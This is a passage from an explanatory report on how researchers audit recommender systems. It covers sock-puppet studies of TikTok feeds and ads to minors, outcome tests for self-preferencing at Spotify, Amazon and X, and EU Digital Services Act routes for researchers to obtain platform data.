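| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Both ways of showing disinterest reduced how much of a topic appeared in the feed. In a preliminary test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that used the button. The button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of the fifteen main runs. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a real reduction may still be smaller than users expect when they press the button.

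We would expect a relapse from a system that maximises engagement, since the account has started watching the topic again. It can happen only if the feed still contains a few videos on the topic. TikTok might include them to check whether the person's taste has changed, or they might be popular with everyone. Cooking was the most common topic in untrained feeds and relapsed most reliably, which suggests that the supply of videos matters. But fitness was as rare as sports betting in those feeds and relapsed twice as often after skipping, so supply can't be the whole explanation.

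### How feeds drift on polarising topics

For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts with US locations in September 2025 and January 2026 and collected more than 80,000 videos. Each account used TikTok for up to an hour a day over 9 or 15 days. A language model read the description and a transcript of each video, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that matched its topic and point of view.

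The first 32 accounts were trained on equal numbers of videos about cooking and one polarising topic (a flat earth, vaccination, climate change or US politics). Videos on the two topics soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of these were about cooking. Repeating the training on the polarising topic after three days barely changed this.

Another 32 accounts, eight per topic, were trained only on their polarising topic but also watched any cooking videos that appeared later. Over the whole study, the climate accounts received a total of six videos on their topic, the vaccination accounts 126, the flat-earth accounts 735 and the politics accounts 5,117. Politics filled about 60% to 80% of the politics accounts' feeds after the first day, whereas cooking eventually dominated the feeds of the other three groups.

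TikTok may be suppressing topics that attract misinformation, which would fall under platform integrity on Franck and Peitz's list of objectives, but a system that optimises only engagement could do the same if it predicted that cooking videos would get more likes. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity explains everything, since the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics were used a similar number of times, around 20 to 30 million. But hashtag counts don't measure how many recent, recommendable videos TikTok had on each topic, or how other viewers reacted to them.

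Four more accounts watched political videos from both sides. They received far more content opposing the American right than supporting it. The imbalance grew slightly, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on the researchers' scale, which means the share of partisan videos opposing the right rose from about 85% to 90%. Some earlier audits had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning content. Pecher and colleagues note that the news at the time may have influenced their result.

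The politics accounts may also show exploration. Towards the end of the third and sixth days, the share of videos matching their interests dropped to about 20%, then recovered. This could happen because the system periodically rechecks people's tastes, or because it is temporarily short of good political videos. Pecher and colleagues define exploration simply as recommendations outside the account's interests, so their definition covers both cases.

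### Comments with a fixed supply

Changes in the available content are less of a problem when auditing comment sections, because everyone watching a video is shown comments from the same pool. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) trained 20 accounts to appear left- or right-leaning. They kept the 17 whose feeds showed the training had worked and added five untrained accounts as controls. In April 2025 they recorded the comments TikTok showed these accounts under 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 US election.

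The accounts saw nearly the same comments, but sometimes in a different order. On about a quarter of the videos, the order clearly differed more between political groups than within them. Yan and Wu examined five videos with a good mix of opinions, all from the broadcaster C-SPAN. On some of them, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments nearer the top. The pattern for left-leaning comments was inconsistent.

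Ranking agreeable comments first could keep people reading, and according to the paper, Kuaishou has begun to optimise for time spent in comment sections. The order of comments on TikTok shows personalisation that differences in the available comments can't explain, but the order alone doesn't establish that TikTok is also optimising for this.

Yan and Wu's training also complicates the finding that watching is the strongest signal. In a pilot test, passively watching partisan videos did not create a clear political preference in the feed. The training worked only when the accounts first searched for channels such as Fox News or MSNBC and then watched their videos. Watching may be a strong signal when an account treats some videos in the feed differently from others, but a weak one when it just plays a series of videos.

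Yan and Wu considered an account's training successful if more than 35% of its feed was political. They based this threshold on Vombatkere and colleagues' range of 30% to 50%, and described the remainder as novel content. The design of their audit therefore assumes that the remainder is novel.

### Advertising and the profiling of minors

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik et al., 2026) examined whether TikTok matches advertising to children's interests. The DSA forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling, but its definition of an advertisement covers only content that someone pays the platform to promote. It excludes, for example, a video for which a cosmetics company pays the influencer rather than the platform.

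The researchers paired accounts registered as 16 or 17 years old with accounts registered as 20 or 21. The two accounts in a pair had the same gender and interest and ran at the same time. Three pairs, with interests in beauty, fitness and gaming, ran on TikTok from German locations for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. They received 7,095 videos, of which a vision-language model classified 1,346 as advertising. The researchers had to drop a fourth pair, with an interest in politics, because the model handled AI-generated satire poorly.

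Solarova and colleagues calculated what share of the advertising shown to each account matched its interest. To get the profiling effect, they subtracted the share on the same topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. For the minor interested in beauty, 92% of the influencer and brand content was about beauty, compared with 6% for the other two minors, so the effect was 86 percentage points.

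| | Formal advertisements | Influencer and brand content |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | Too few to judge | 84 to 93 points |
| Adults | 10 to 16 points | 60 to 87 points |

The study emphasises that profiling was five to eight times stronger in influencer content for minors than in formal advertisements for adults. That comparison varies both the age group and the type of advertising. Influencer content was also closely matched to adults' interests, so most of the difference comes from the type of advertising. The finding that TikTok doesn't profile minors for formal advertisements rests on only 28 such advertisements, seen by three minors in total.

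The study shows that commercial content matching a minor's interests reaches them through the ordinary feed. A system that only predicts engagement could produce the same result, because it would show beauty videos to someone who watches them, and some would contain undisclosed advertising. The study therefore doesn't show that TikTok selects videos because they are commercial. To find a separate advertising objective, researchers would have to check whether commercial videos get more exposure than equally engaging videos without a sponsor.

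### A program that learns how to steer a feed

In all these audits, the researchers decided in advance how an account would react. AutoLike is designed to choose the reactions by reinforcement learning. An auditor chooses a target, such as sad videos about mental health, and the program tries actions such as liking, watching, bookmarking or skipping, and learns which ones bring the feed closer to the target.

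It gives each video a score from 0 to 1 for topic and another for negative sentiment. The reward is

1 − (distance from the target) / √2,

where √2 is the largest possible distance. If the target is (1, 1) and the next video scores (0.6, 0.8), the distance is 0.45 and the reward is 0.68. The program must itself balance exploration and exploitation.

On TikTok, Le and colleagues ran only a simplified version that didn't learn. It liked videos that a classifier scored as close enough to the target and skipped the rest. The full version would have needed thousands of videos for each target, at about 30 seconds a video, and TikTok's bot detection sometimes stopped the accounts from watching more.

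The simplified version went through about 150 videos in each experiment. When it sought pet videos, it received about three times as many of them as a control that only scrolled. When it sought sports videos, it received about twice as many. Seeking sad videos on any topic made no noticeable difference. When it sought sad videos about mental health, it received twice as many as the control by the end of the training phase, and the ratio reached three during the next 50 videos, when it skipped every video. Each experiment was a single run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

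A learning version could help auditors find how few actions it takes to reach harmful content, but it would face a difficulty that the simple rule avoids. The program bases its decision on the current video, while TikTok's response depends on the account's whole history, so the same like on the same kind of video could have different effects on the first day and the fifth.

### Matched accounts to separate two kinds of learning

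None of these audits tests whether TikTok gives weight to information beyond what it adds to engagement. Researchers could test this with clones and a way of reading feeds without influencing them. Suppose they prepare two groups of 20 accounts. Each account has seen 40 videos on one minor topic and only four on another, and has finished a quarter of the videos on each. The two topics are gardening and pottery, and the researchers choose at random which one each account has seen less. The first group finishes nearly every cooking video, so no discovery about gardening or pottery could improve those feeds much. The second group finishes only a third of the cooking videos, so a new favourite would be valuable. The researchers then read the next 200 videos in each feed and count the gardening and pottery videos that already have millions of views, since TikTok has little left to learn about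 those videos. If the less-seen topic appears more often than the other only in the second group, that points to instrumental learning. If it appears more often in the first group too, the result better fits learning as a separate objective.

With 20 accounts, each group provides 4,000 places in the feed, just above the roughly 3,800 needed for a good chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 3%. Videos in the same feed are not fully independent, so in practice each group would need more accounts.

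Even a clear difference in the first group could come from a standard exploration method, a rule that adds variety, or the platform's interest in advertising revenue. The researchers could check the advertising explanation by repeating the test with topics that advertisers pay very different amounts for.

Account age is a serious difficulty because TikTok may explore more with new accounts, as Pecher and colleagues acknowledge. A few hundred videos may be too little evidence that someone cares only about cooking, in which case trials in the first group would still be instrumental. The accounts would have to behave consistently for weeks or months, during which TikTok could change its algorithm. Cloning shortens the preparation, but the cloned accounts would still be new.

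The supply of content is harder to control in a feed than in a comment section. TikTok could show a popular gardening video to every account during the test, regardless of what it knows about each account. Running all the accounts at once and varying which topic is unfamiliar would control for much of this. It is harder to match TikTok's predictions for the two topics, because TikTok has only four reactions to the unfamiliar one. Donated histories could help by showing how often real cooking enthusiasts finish gardening and pottery videos.

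Bot detection could ruin the test without the researchers noticing. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of their audit and 15 more afterwards. Researchers can see a ban, but they may not know when TikTok merely suspects that an account is automated. TikTok has little reason to learn a suspected bot's tastes, and researchers might take the resulting lack of trials as evidence of how TikTok treats people. Separately, a platform's rules may not allow automated collection.

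## Tests for paid, own and favoured content

Favouritism is easier to test for than learning because it has an identifiable beneficiary, such as the platform's own brand, a paying advertiser or a particular account. An auditor can sort items into groups and compare how the platform treats them. The main difficulty is distinguishing favouritism from popularity. A platform's own videos, for example, may appear near the top because people like them more.

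### The outcome test

Economists trace the outcome test to Gary Becker's work on discrimination in the 1950s. A bank that discriminates against a group requires its members to be more creditworthy than other applicants, so the riskiest borrowers it accepts from that group should repay more often than the riskiest it accepts from other groups.

The same reasoning applies to a feed. A platform that optimises only for engagement fills its slots with the items it expects to get the most engagement. The last items admitted from each group should then get about the same engagement, because otherwise the platform could increase the total by showing fewer items from the weaker group and more from the stronger one. If one group's last admitted items get less engagement, the platform is probably favouring that group for another reason.

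Comparing average viewing times can hide a platform's preference for its own videos. Suppose half of its own videos hold viewers for 90 seconds and half for 30, while every outside video holds them for 40. Its own videos have the higher average, at 60 seconds, but replacing one of the weaker ones with an outside video would add ten seconds of viewing. If the platform has more outside videos available and still shows the weaker video, it must value showing its own work at ten seconds of viewing or more, unless it has misjudged the video.

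Averages can also make a fair platform seem to favour its own videos. Suppose a platform recommends any video that holds viewers for at least 40 seconds. All of its own videos hold viewers for 45 seconds, while half of the outside videos hold them for 45 seconds and half for 200. The platform's own videos then average 45 seconds and the outside videos 122.5, although the platform applies the same standard to both.

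Auditors usually see only averages. They don't know the scores, so they can't tell which items barely got in, and they never see the rejected ones. Public view counts don't help much, because they combine views from people for whom a video was an obvious recommendation with views from people for whom it was a borderline one.

### Finding the margin in a ranked list

A ranked list gives the auditor more to work with, because each position reflects a decision to put one item above another. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, used this to derive a test. If a ranker optimises only for the outcome, the platform's own videos should do at least as well on average as the outside videos directly below them. The same must hold with the groups reversed. They also proved that an auditor who sees only ranks, groups and outcomes has no other way to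 test the ranker.

Position complicates the comparison because people click more on whatever is higher up. Suppose the platform's own video gets 52 clicks in third place, an outside video gets 50 in fourth, and an experiment has shown that videos get 10% more clicks in third place than in fourth. The outside video would have got 55 clicks in third place, so the platform's video fails the test despite getting more clicks.

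Passing the test doesn't prove that a platform is neutral, because a bonus smaller than the quality gap between neighbouring candidates may go undetected. If the candidates' quality is evenly spread, the expected gap is about 10% of the quality range with nine candidates and 0.1% with 999. An auditor would usually miss a bonus worth 2% of the range in the short list, but could find it in the long one with enough data.

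Roth and colleagues checked the method on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that notified members about jobs. They had the algorithm's scores for about 193,000 jobs and used them to rank up to eleven candidates for each. They measured the outcome by combining applications with attention from recruiters. When a woman ranked directly above a man, the man did better on average at all ten positions they compared, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. Men also did better than women with the same score, which confirmed the result.

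Roth and colleagues note that an algorithm can behave as if it penalised a group, even if nobody intended it to, because its training data understate that group's results. Failing an outcome test therefore shows either a second objective or a systematic prediction error. LinkedIn has since retired that version of the algorithm.

The auditor must also measure the outcome the platform cares about. *On Outcome Tests of Bias* uses the example of judges setting bail to examine when perfect knowledge of the borderline cases would be enough to reveal bias, and treats the decision-maker as weighing benefits against costs. A video service might likewise recommend a slightly less engaging video because it pays less for the rights. An auditor who measured only viewing time would detect the favouritism but not the reason for it.

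### Independent labels on Spotify

Spotify's New Music Friday playlists suit this kind of test unusually well because human editors rank the songs, and each song keeps its rank for its seven days on the list. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021), in *Playlisting Favorites*, studied 14,747 top-20 entries in 26 countries from April to December 2017. They treated the rank as the editors' forecast of a song's success and compared it with how often people then streamed the song.

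The editors seemed to rank songs by expected streams. Songs in first place had a more than 80% chance of reaching their country's daily top 200, compared with about 50% for songs in fifth place and 25% for those in tenth. Only about half of the relationship between rank and streams came from the exposure a high rank brings, so the rest reflected the editors' ability to pick hits.

The test suggested that Spotify's editors favoured songs from independent labels. At the same rank, these songs got fewer streams than songs from major labels, as if the editors had moved them up by about two places. Many people in the industry had suspected Spotify of favouring the major labels, which owned about 6% of the company in 2018. Songs by women got a boost of about 1.4 places, though the difference appeared only outside the top ten.

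Aguiar and colleagues also worked out how much more the editors must have valued a stream of an independent-label song than a stream of a major-label song. Suppose independent songs in second place average 80,000 streams, while major-label songs average 120,000 in first place and 100,000 in third. Editors who put the independent song above the third-placed one must value its streams at more than 100/80 = 1.25 times a major-label stream, but no more than 120/80 = 1.5 times, or they would have put it first. With the real data, the weight that fit best was between 1.40 and 1.45 for independent labels and between 1.08 and 1.17 for women.

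A more conventional method, comparing songs with similar musical features by artists with similar past success, was misleading. It made independent songs appear to rank about one place too low, presumably because the editors knew things about the songs that these variables don't capture. The outcome test avoids this problem because the rank already reflects whatever the editors knew.

It has a different weakness, which is that major labels may promote their songs more after the list comes out. The result hardly changed when the researchers counted only first-week streams, or when they allowed for the other playlists a song was on. But these checks capture promotion outside Spotify only indirectly.

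The reason for the boost is also uncertain. Aguiar and colleagues suggest that Spotify was responding to criticism, or that it wanted to weaken the major labels before the next round of royalty negotiations. The editors may also have overestimated independent songs. The boost varied considerably between countries, which suggests that local judgement mattered at least as much as any company-wide policy. The finding covers only one set of playlists with human editors, so it is weak evidence about Spotify's personalised recommendations.

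In 2020 Spotify announced Discovery Mode, which features an artist's songs more often in personalised listening sessions in exchange for a lower royalty. Outsiders therefore don't need a test to know that payment affects these sessions, but an outcome test could still measure how much listening Spotify gives up to save on royalties.

### Amazon's own brands

Outsiders rarely know how many units of each product Amazon sells, so most studies of its search results compare products with similar observable characteristics. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recorded 228,281 search results through a browser extension installed by 184 American shoppers. Within a search, Amazon's brands ranked about six places higher than other products, but they were also cheaper and had more reviews. After controlling for price, ratings, delivery and how well the product matched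 the search, the researchers found an advantage of just under four places.

Sponsored products, which sellers pay to promote, ranked six to seven places higher than similar unsponsored ones. Amazon brands also ranked higher than similar products, with an advantage 30% to 60% as large across several versions of the analysis. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that click and purchase rates, which they couldn't see, might justify the higher ranking. Their comparison therefore controls for what shoppers can see on the page, but not for the engagement Amazon expects.

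Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, found a larger advantage, 24 places. He ran 100 common searches every week on 22 national Amazon sites from mid-2023 to March 2024 and collected over 8 million listings. Because he had fewer control variables than Farronato and colleagues, he calls the gap a "rank differential" rather than bias.

His stronger evidence is that the advantage suddenly fell from about 30 places to about 20 in the autumn of 2023, while the ranks of other large brands stayed roughly constant. The appeal of batteries and bath towels doesn't normally change within weeks, so Amazon had probably changed how it treated its own brands. That September, the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, which forbids gatekeepers to rank their own products more favourably than similar ones from others.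 The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon the same month, partly over its search results.

A revised version, *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (Waldfogel, 2024), reports the change in the EU, the US and elsewhere. About three quarters of the change came from a shift in which Amazon products appeared on the first three pages. The share of Amazon products still on sale that appeared there in a given week fell from nearly 55% before October to roughly 45% afterwards, while the share for other products stayed near 57%.

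The products that dropped out are good candidates for the last items admitted. If they had sold worse than the products that replaced them, that would be strong evidence of earlier favouritism. Waldfogel had no sales figures to check this. In slides from February 2025, he called his approach an "expedient (feasible) alternative" to a test that needs data on quantities sold and on how much a better rank increases sales (Waldfogel, 2025).

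Amazon replied in its March 2024 compliance report that its ranking models don't distinguish between its own products and other sellers', and that favouring its own would risk customers' trust. Waldfogel answers that if the ranking was neutral in March 2024, it must have favoured Amazon before the change. But the earlier ranking may have been neutral, and Amazon may then have demoted its own brands as a precaution. The sudden change is good evidence that Amazon treated its brands differently from others either before or after it, but doesn't show which.

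Other researchers doubt that search rank is the right measure. *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025) contrasts Waldfogel's result with a 2023 study by Jürgensmeier and Skiera, who wanted to count all the exposure a product gets, including carousels and notifications. With that measure, they found little evidence of systematic self-preferencing on Amazon in three countries. Their study came out before Waldfogel's, so it offers a rival method but does not directly rebut his result.

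In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) came closer to an outcome test by observing what people chose. Their extension hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers and hid randomly selected products from others. The 1,579 participants picked products for a wish list, knowing they had a one-in-three chance of receiving one. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much people valued each product, including qualities that don't appear on the page.

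Amazon's brands ranked about six places higher than products with the same visible features. Allowing for estimated hidden appeal reduced the gap only to about five places. But when the researchers simulated moving Amazon's brands down five or six places, shoppers were about 0.3% worse off, because some people particularly like these brands and benefit from finding them quickly. A ranking can therefore favour a brand relative to its average appeal and still suit the people who use it.

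The simulation covers only the short run and depends on assumptions about how shoppers respond to prices. One of its three authors, Andrey Fradkin, joined Amazon in August 2025, after the research was complete.

Haupt (2026), in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, argues that outcome-based tests measure the right thing where researchers can estimate the effect of a different ranking. Reimers and Waldfogel, in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, propose such a test. They call a ranking biased if another one could have made buyers better off without hurting sellers, or the reverse. By this definition, a platform that cares much more about sellers than about buyers isn't biased.

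Sites can also show favouritism by penalising some listings. Garcia Pires and colleagues cite evidence that travel sites rank hotels lower if the hotels offer cheaper rooms on competing sites. The travel sites may do this to protect their position, but ranking only by expected bookings could have the same effect, since guests who find a cheaper room elsewhere will book it there. To separate the two motives, an auditor would have to compare hotels with the same expected bookings on the site.

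### Favoured accounts

Elon Musk's account on X is a prominent case of suspected favouritism. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000 after one of his tweets drew fewer views than a similar one from President Biden. Musk called reports of a boost false and said that his likes and views over the previous six months, relative to his follower count, proved it.

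Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed Twitter feeds from the same weeks. The algorithmic feed nearly doubled Musk's reach, either because of a boost or because the algorithm predicted more engagement. The president's official account, which came second in both feeds, reached 68 people through the algorithmic feed and 74 through the chronological one. A boost can also go undetected in such data. Accounts that had paid for verification gained no more visibility than unverified ones, although the code that Twitter released a month later multiplied the scores of paying accounts.

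Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic (2024), in *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*, looked for a change over time, as Waldfogel did with Amazon, and found one around 13 July 2024, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump. Views of Musk's posts then rose by about 138% and retweets by about 238%, a larger increase than for the other prominent accounts in the comparison. They interpreted this as a possible change to the algorithm in Musk's favour. Musk's 2023 denial concerned the earlier accusation, not this one.

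Public interest in Musk had clearly changed, because a gunman had tried to kill Trump that day and Musk had just entered the campaign. Comparing Musk with his earlier self and with other accounts therefore doesn't hold engagement constant. The figures also imply that retweets per view rose by about 42%. We would expect that rate to fall if X had simply pushed his posts to people who cared less about them. A boost is still possible, because a surge of interest could have hidden it.

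The second comparison is more suggestive. After the break, Republican-leaning accounts gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones, but did not gain likes or retweets in the same way. Favouritism would produce roughly this pattern, but the pattern also often appears when posts reach a wider audience for any reason, because the additional viewers tend to be less interested than the first ones.

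### Chosen videos and political topics on TikTok

TikTok staff almost certainly choose some videos to promote, a practice called "heating". Forbes reported in January 2023 that, according to an internal document, heated videos accounted for 1% to 2% of daily views. TikTok had used heating to attract influencers and brands, and some employees had reportedly misused it to promote their own accounts. TikTok replied that it promotes some videos to diversify what people see and to introduce celebrities and new creators, and that the promoted videos make up about 0.002% of videos in American feeds.

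Both figures could be right if TikTok was counting distinct videos. Heating one video in 50,000 could produce 1% of all views if heated videos averaged 500 times as many views as the average video. The share of views is the better measure of how much heating affects what people see.

The reports show that some exposure doesn't come from the ranking model, but not how much engagement TikTok gives up for it, because staff may choose videos that would have done well anyway. An outcome test would compare how long people watch heated videos with how long the same people watch the videos that narrowly missed a place in the feed. Outsiders can't run this test without a list of heated videos and TikTok's logs.

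*Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China* (Finkelstein et al., 2025) tested for political favouritism. The researchers used new accounts to search TikTok, Instagram and YouTube for terms sensitive to the Chinese government, such as "Tiananmen" and "Uyghur". On TikTok, videos critical of the Chinese Communist Party received nearly four times as many likes and comments as favourable ones, yet the search results contained nearly three times as many favourable videos. The researchers found no such mismatch on the other two platforms.

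TikTok dismissed an earlier version of this research as an experiment designed to reach a predetermined conclusion, and said that fake accounts with prescribed behaviour don't reflect what real users experience. The second objection is weaker here than it would be for a personalised feed, because new accounts are a reasonable way to find out what TikTok shows before it knows anything about the user.

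Comparing exposure with engagement follows the logic of an outcome test, but the comparison uses averages and omits watch time, which TikTok's leaked formula included. People may watch a video about food in Xinjiang to the end without commenting, and comment on a political one to argue. The supply of videos may also differ between platforms, especially if someone is producing favourable ones in bulk. The mismatch is a reason for suspicion, and better evidence than a simple count of favourable videos, but it doesn't show that TikTok changed its ranking for political reasons. The study also concerns search, so it is weak evidence about the For You feed.

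### Why outcome tests suit favouritism better than learning

Exploration also shows people items that perform worse at first. Suppose a new creator's video holds viewers for 30 seconds, compared with 40 for an established creator's. If one such new video in twenty is a hit that later adds 400 seconds of viewing per trial, the expected gain is 20 seconds. Showing the new video is then worth 50 seconds, so a platform that optimises only for engagement should show it. The platform would appear to favour new creators in an outcome test that counts only the first viewing.

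Exploration could affect the Spotify result. Editors may have had less information about artists on independent labels and given them better places partly to see how listeners responded. To reduce this problem, auditors can limit the test to items with a long record, such as batteries with thousands of reviews. If the platform's own brand still ranks higher than its sales justify, exploration is a poor explanation.

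An auditor can't easily adapt this method to detect learning. Anyone can see whether a product is an Amazon brand or a post is by Musk, but whether a video is informative to the platform depends on what the platform already knows about the video and the viewer. Even if the auditor knew that too, poor performance at first wouldn't show whether the platform was learning only to increase engagement. Finding out would take a long experiment of a kind that usually only platforms can run.

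## Legal rights to information about recommender systems

Platforms usually keep the results of their long experiments to themselves, but European Union law can oblige the largest ones to share internal data. The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. These rules cover Meta, X, Google and TikTok, as well as shops such as AliExpress and Zalando (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT. The rules don't cover Netflix, because it chooses its own catalogue instead of hosting what others upload.

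No article of the DSA simply requires a platform to say what its recommender optimises, but several require information that bears on the question.

| Article | Duty | Who gets the information | What it can reveal about objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of recommendations | Everyone | Important signals in the scoring formula |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Regulators; the public gets a version that may omit confidential parts | Known side effects, and changes made to limit them |
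| 37 | Undergo a yearly independent audit | Same as above | Whether the company's account matches its system |
| 38 | Offer recommendations without profiling | Every user | What changes when the system ignores the user's profile |
| 40(1)–(3) | Give regulators data and explain algorithms | The Commission and national regulators | Potentially the formula, training targets, launch metrics and purpose |
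| 40(4) | Give vetted researchers internal data | Researchers with an approved project | Test results, recommendation histories, internal documents |
| 40(12) | Give researchers publicly accessible data | Researchers who meet the conditions | What the system could have recommended, but not why it chose an item |

### Statements, risk reports and audits

Article 27 requires companies to disclose the most important criteria their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. Explaining why comes close to stating the system's objective, but a company can answer that it gives heavy weight to follows because they show interest, without stating that objective.

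Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks. Their reports are mainly about effects, but a company may have to explain parts of its ranking to show that it is limiting those effects.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 report. TikTok uses "dispersion models" to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that its rules allow but that may become harmful with repetition. These models might explain why an unfamiliar video interrupts a TikTok feed, as might exploration and the prevention of boredom. TikTok doesn't disclose in the report how much repetition it tolerates, so outsiders can't tell which interruptions the models cause.

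The report also rates "Online Engagement Risks" as a single category, at medium-high before TikTok's countermeasures and medium after them. As part of its evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos TikTok doesn't remove, so these figures can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

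Independent auditors should be able to find out more, because the DSA requires platforms to give them access to relevant data and answer their questions. They check compliance with Article 27, so they can compare a platform's published parameters with its actual system. However, the platform pays for the audit, and the auditor's task is to check compliance, which doesn't require finding out why the company chose a certain weight.

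In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warned of "audit-washing", in which platforms use vague audits to legitimise what they are already doing. They proposed that auditors turn each broad risk into a scenario specific enough to test. A scenario names the people affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequences. One example is a young adult in a personal crisis whose timeline shows too much content about self-harm.

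Learning about users could be part of such a scenario. Suppose a video app shows diet videos to new teenage users to find out whether they are interested. An auditor could measure the harm from this exploration by asking for the logs of these trials, counting how many involved extreme diets, and comparing that with what the teenagers would otherwise have seen. To learn whether the app explores more than engagement justifies, the auditor would also need its long-term test results.

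Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's arguments against site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But anyone can see whether a site checks ages, whereas a bonus for information could be hidden deep in the ranking code. Scott and Jahangir also caution that the risk reports and audits assess companies against the risks named in the DSA and don't address whether users are safe. Some of the 2026 reports were still unpublished on 1 December.

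### When users switch profiling off

Auditors have learned little about data collection from the option without profiling that Article 38 requires, because a platform could stop using a profile and still keep adding to it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (September 2026) state that while a user has the option without profiling turned on, the platform should not continue to collect and process personal data to profile them. The EDPB also states that platforms should present the two versions equally and not nudge people towards the profiled one.

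If a platform follows this guidance, it will probably stop testing individual users' tastes in the unprofiled feed, even if it values information about users for its own sake, because it is not allowed to add the results to a profile. It could still test new items, because it can count how many people finish a new video without profiling any of them.

Researchers could check whether a platform complies by using two groups of test accounts with the same history of watching cooking videos. They would switch profiling off and run each account through 1,000 videos. If 2% of these are about gardening, each account would see about twenty gardening videos. One group would watch them to the end and the other would skip them. The researchers would then switch profiling back on for both groups. If the first group now gets more gardening videos, the platform has probably used what it learned while profiling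 was off. Finding no difference would prove less, because the platform might have kept the reactions and used them only for advertising.

It is unclear how far the guidance covers advertising. In a factsheet, the EDPB (2025) described the earlier draft as ruling out profiling "for future recommendations". The summary of the final guidelines omits those words, so taken literally it covers profiles for any purpose, including advertising. A platform could argue that Article 38 deals only with recommender systems. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they carry practical weight because the authorities behind them enforce the GDPR.

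The EDPB's guidelines also don't rule out that recommending particular content counts as an automated "decision" under the GDPR, notably if it has serious consequences for someone. Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR* notes that this would bring in safeguards such as transparency, human review and a right to contest the decision. Someone who isn't a researcher, but whose feed had filled with videos about self-harm, might then be able to demand an explanation of the logic behind it. The explanation would probably describe signals and predictions rather than the metric the platform uses to decide which changes to launch.

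### How researchers request internal data

Vetted access under Article 40(4) is the most promising legal route for independent researchers who want to know what a recommender optimises. It can cover personalised recommendation histories and internal documentation, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, lays down the procedure. Its examples of data that researchers can request include:

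- what individual users saw and how they reacted
- the data used to personalise recommendations
- advertising prices and data on how advertisements are targeted
- the results of A/B tests
- records of changes to moderation systems.

The A/B tests are especially relevant because they could show which losses of engagement a company accepted, and for what.

Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but researchers can also ask for data that the catalogues leave out. They apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is Ireland for most of the large platforms. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their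 funding, protect the data, show that they need the data and the time requested, study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them, and publish their results free of charge.

To meet the condition about systemic risks, a researcher could ask whether exploratory recommendations expose minors to harmful videos, and whether the platform could make fewer of them without losing engagement over the following months. The researcher would need a sample of minors' recommendation histories with exploratory recommendations marked, the engagement the system predicted for each item, and the results of any long tests with more or less exploration. The same data would help establish whether the platform values information about its users for its own sake, a question that is unlikely to meet the condition by itself.

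The regulator in the platform's home country has 80 working days to decide, though it can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the dates and conditions of access, and publishes a summary on the portal. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. A platform that never recorded which recommendations were trials could truthfully say that it doesn't have that data.

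The regulator decides on these objections within another 15 days. A platform that disagrees can request mediation within five working days, at its own expense, but the regulator doesn't have to take part. The two sides have 20 working days to start the mediation, which can last up to 40 more. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands. A dispute that used all this time would end about 33 weeks after the researcher applied, assuming the regulator needed no extension and nobody went to court.

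By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms. An EU official said that month that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

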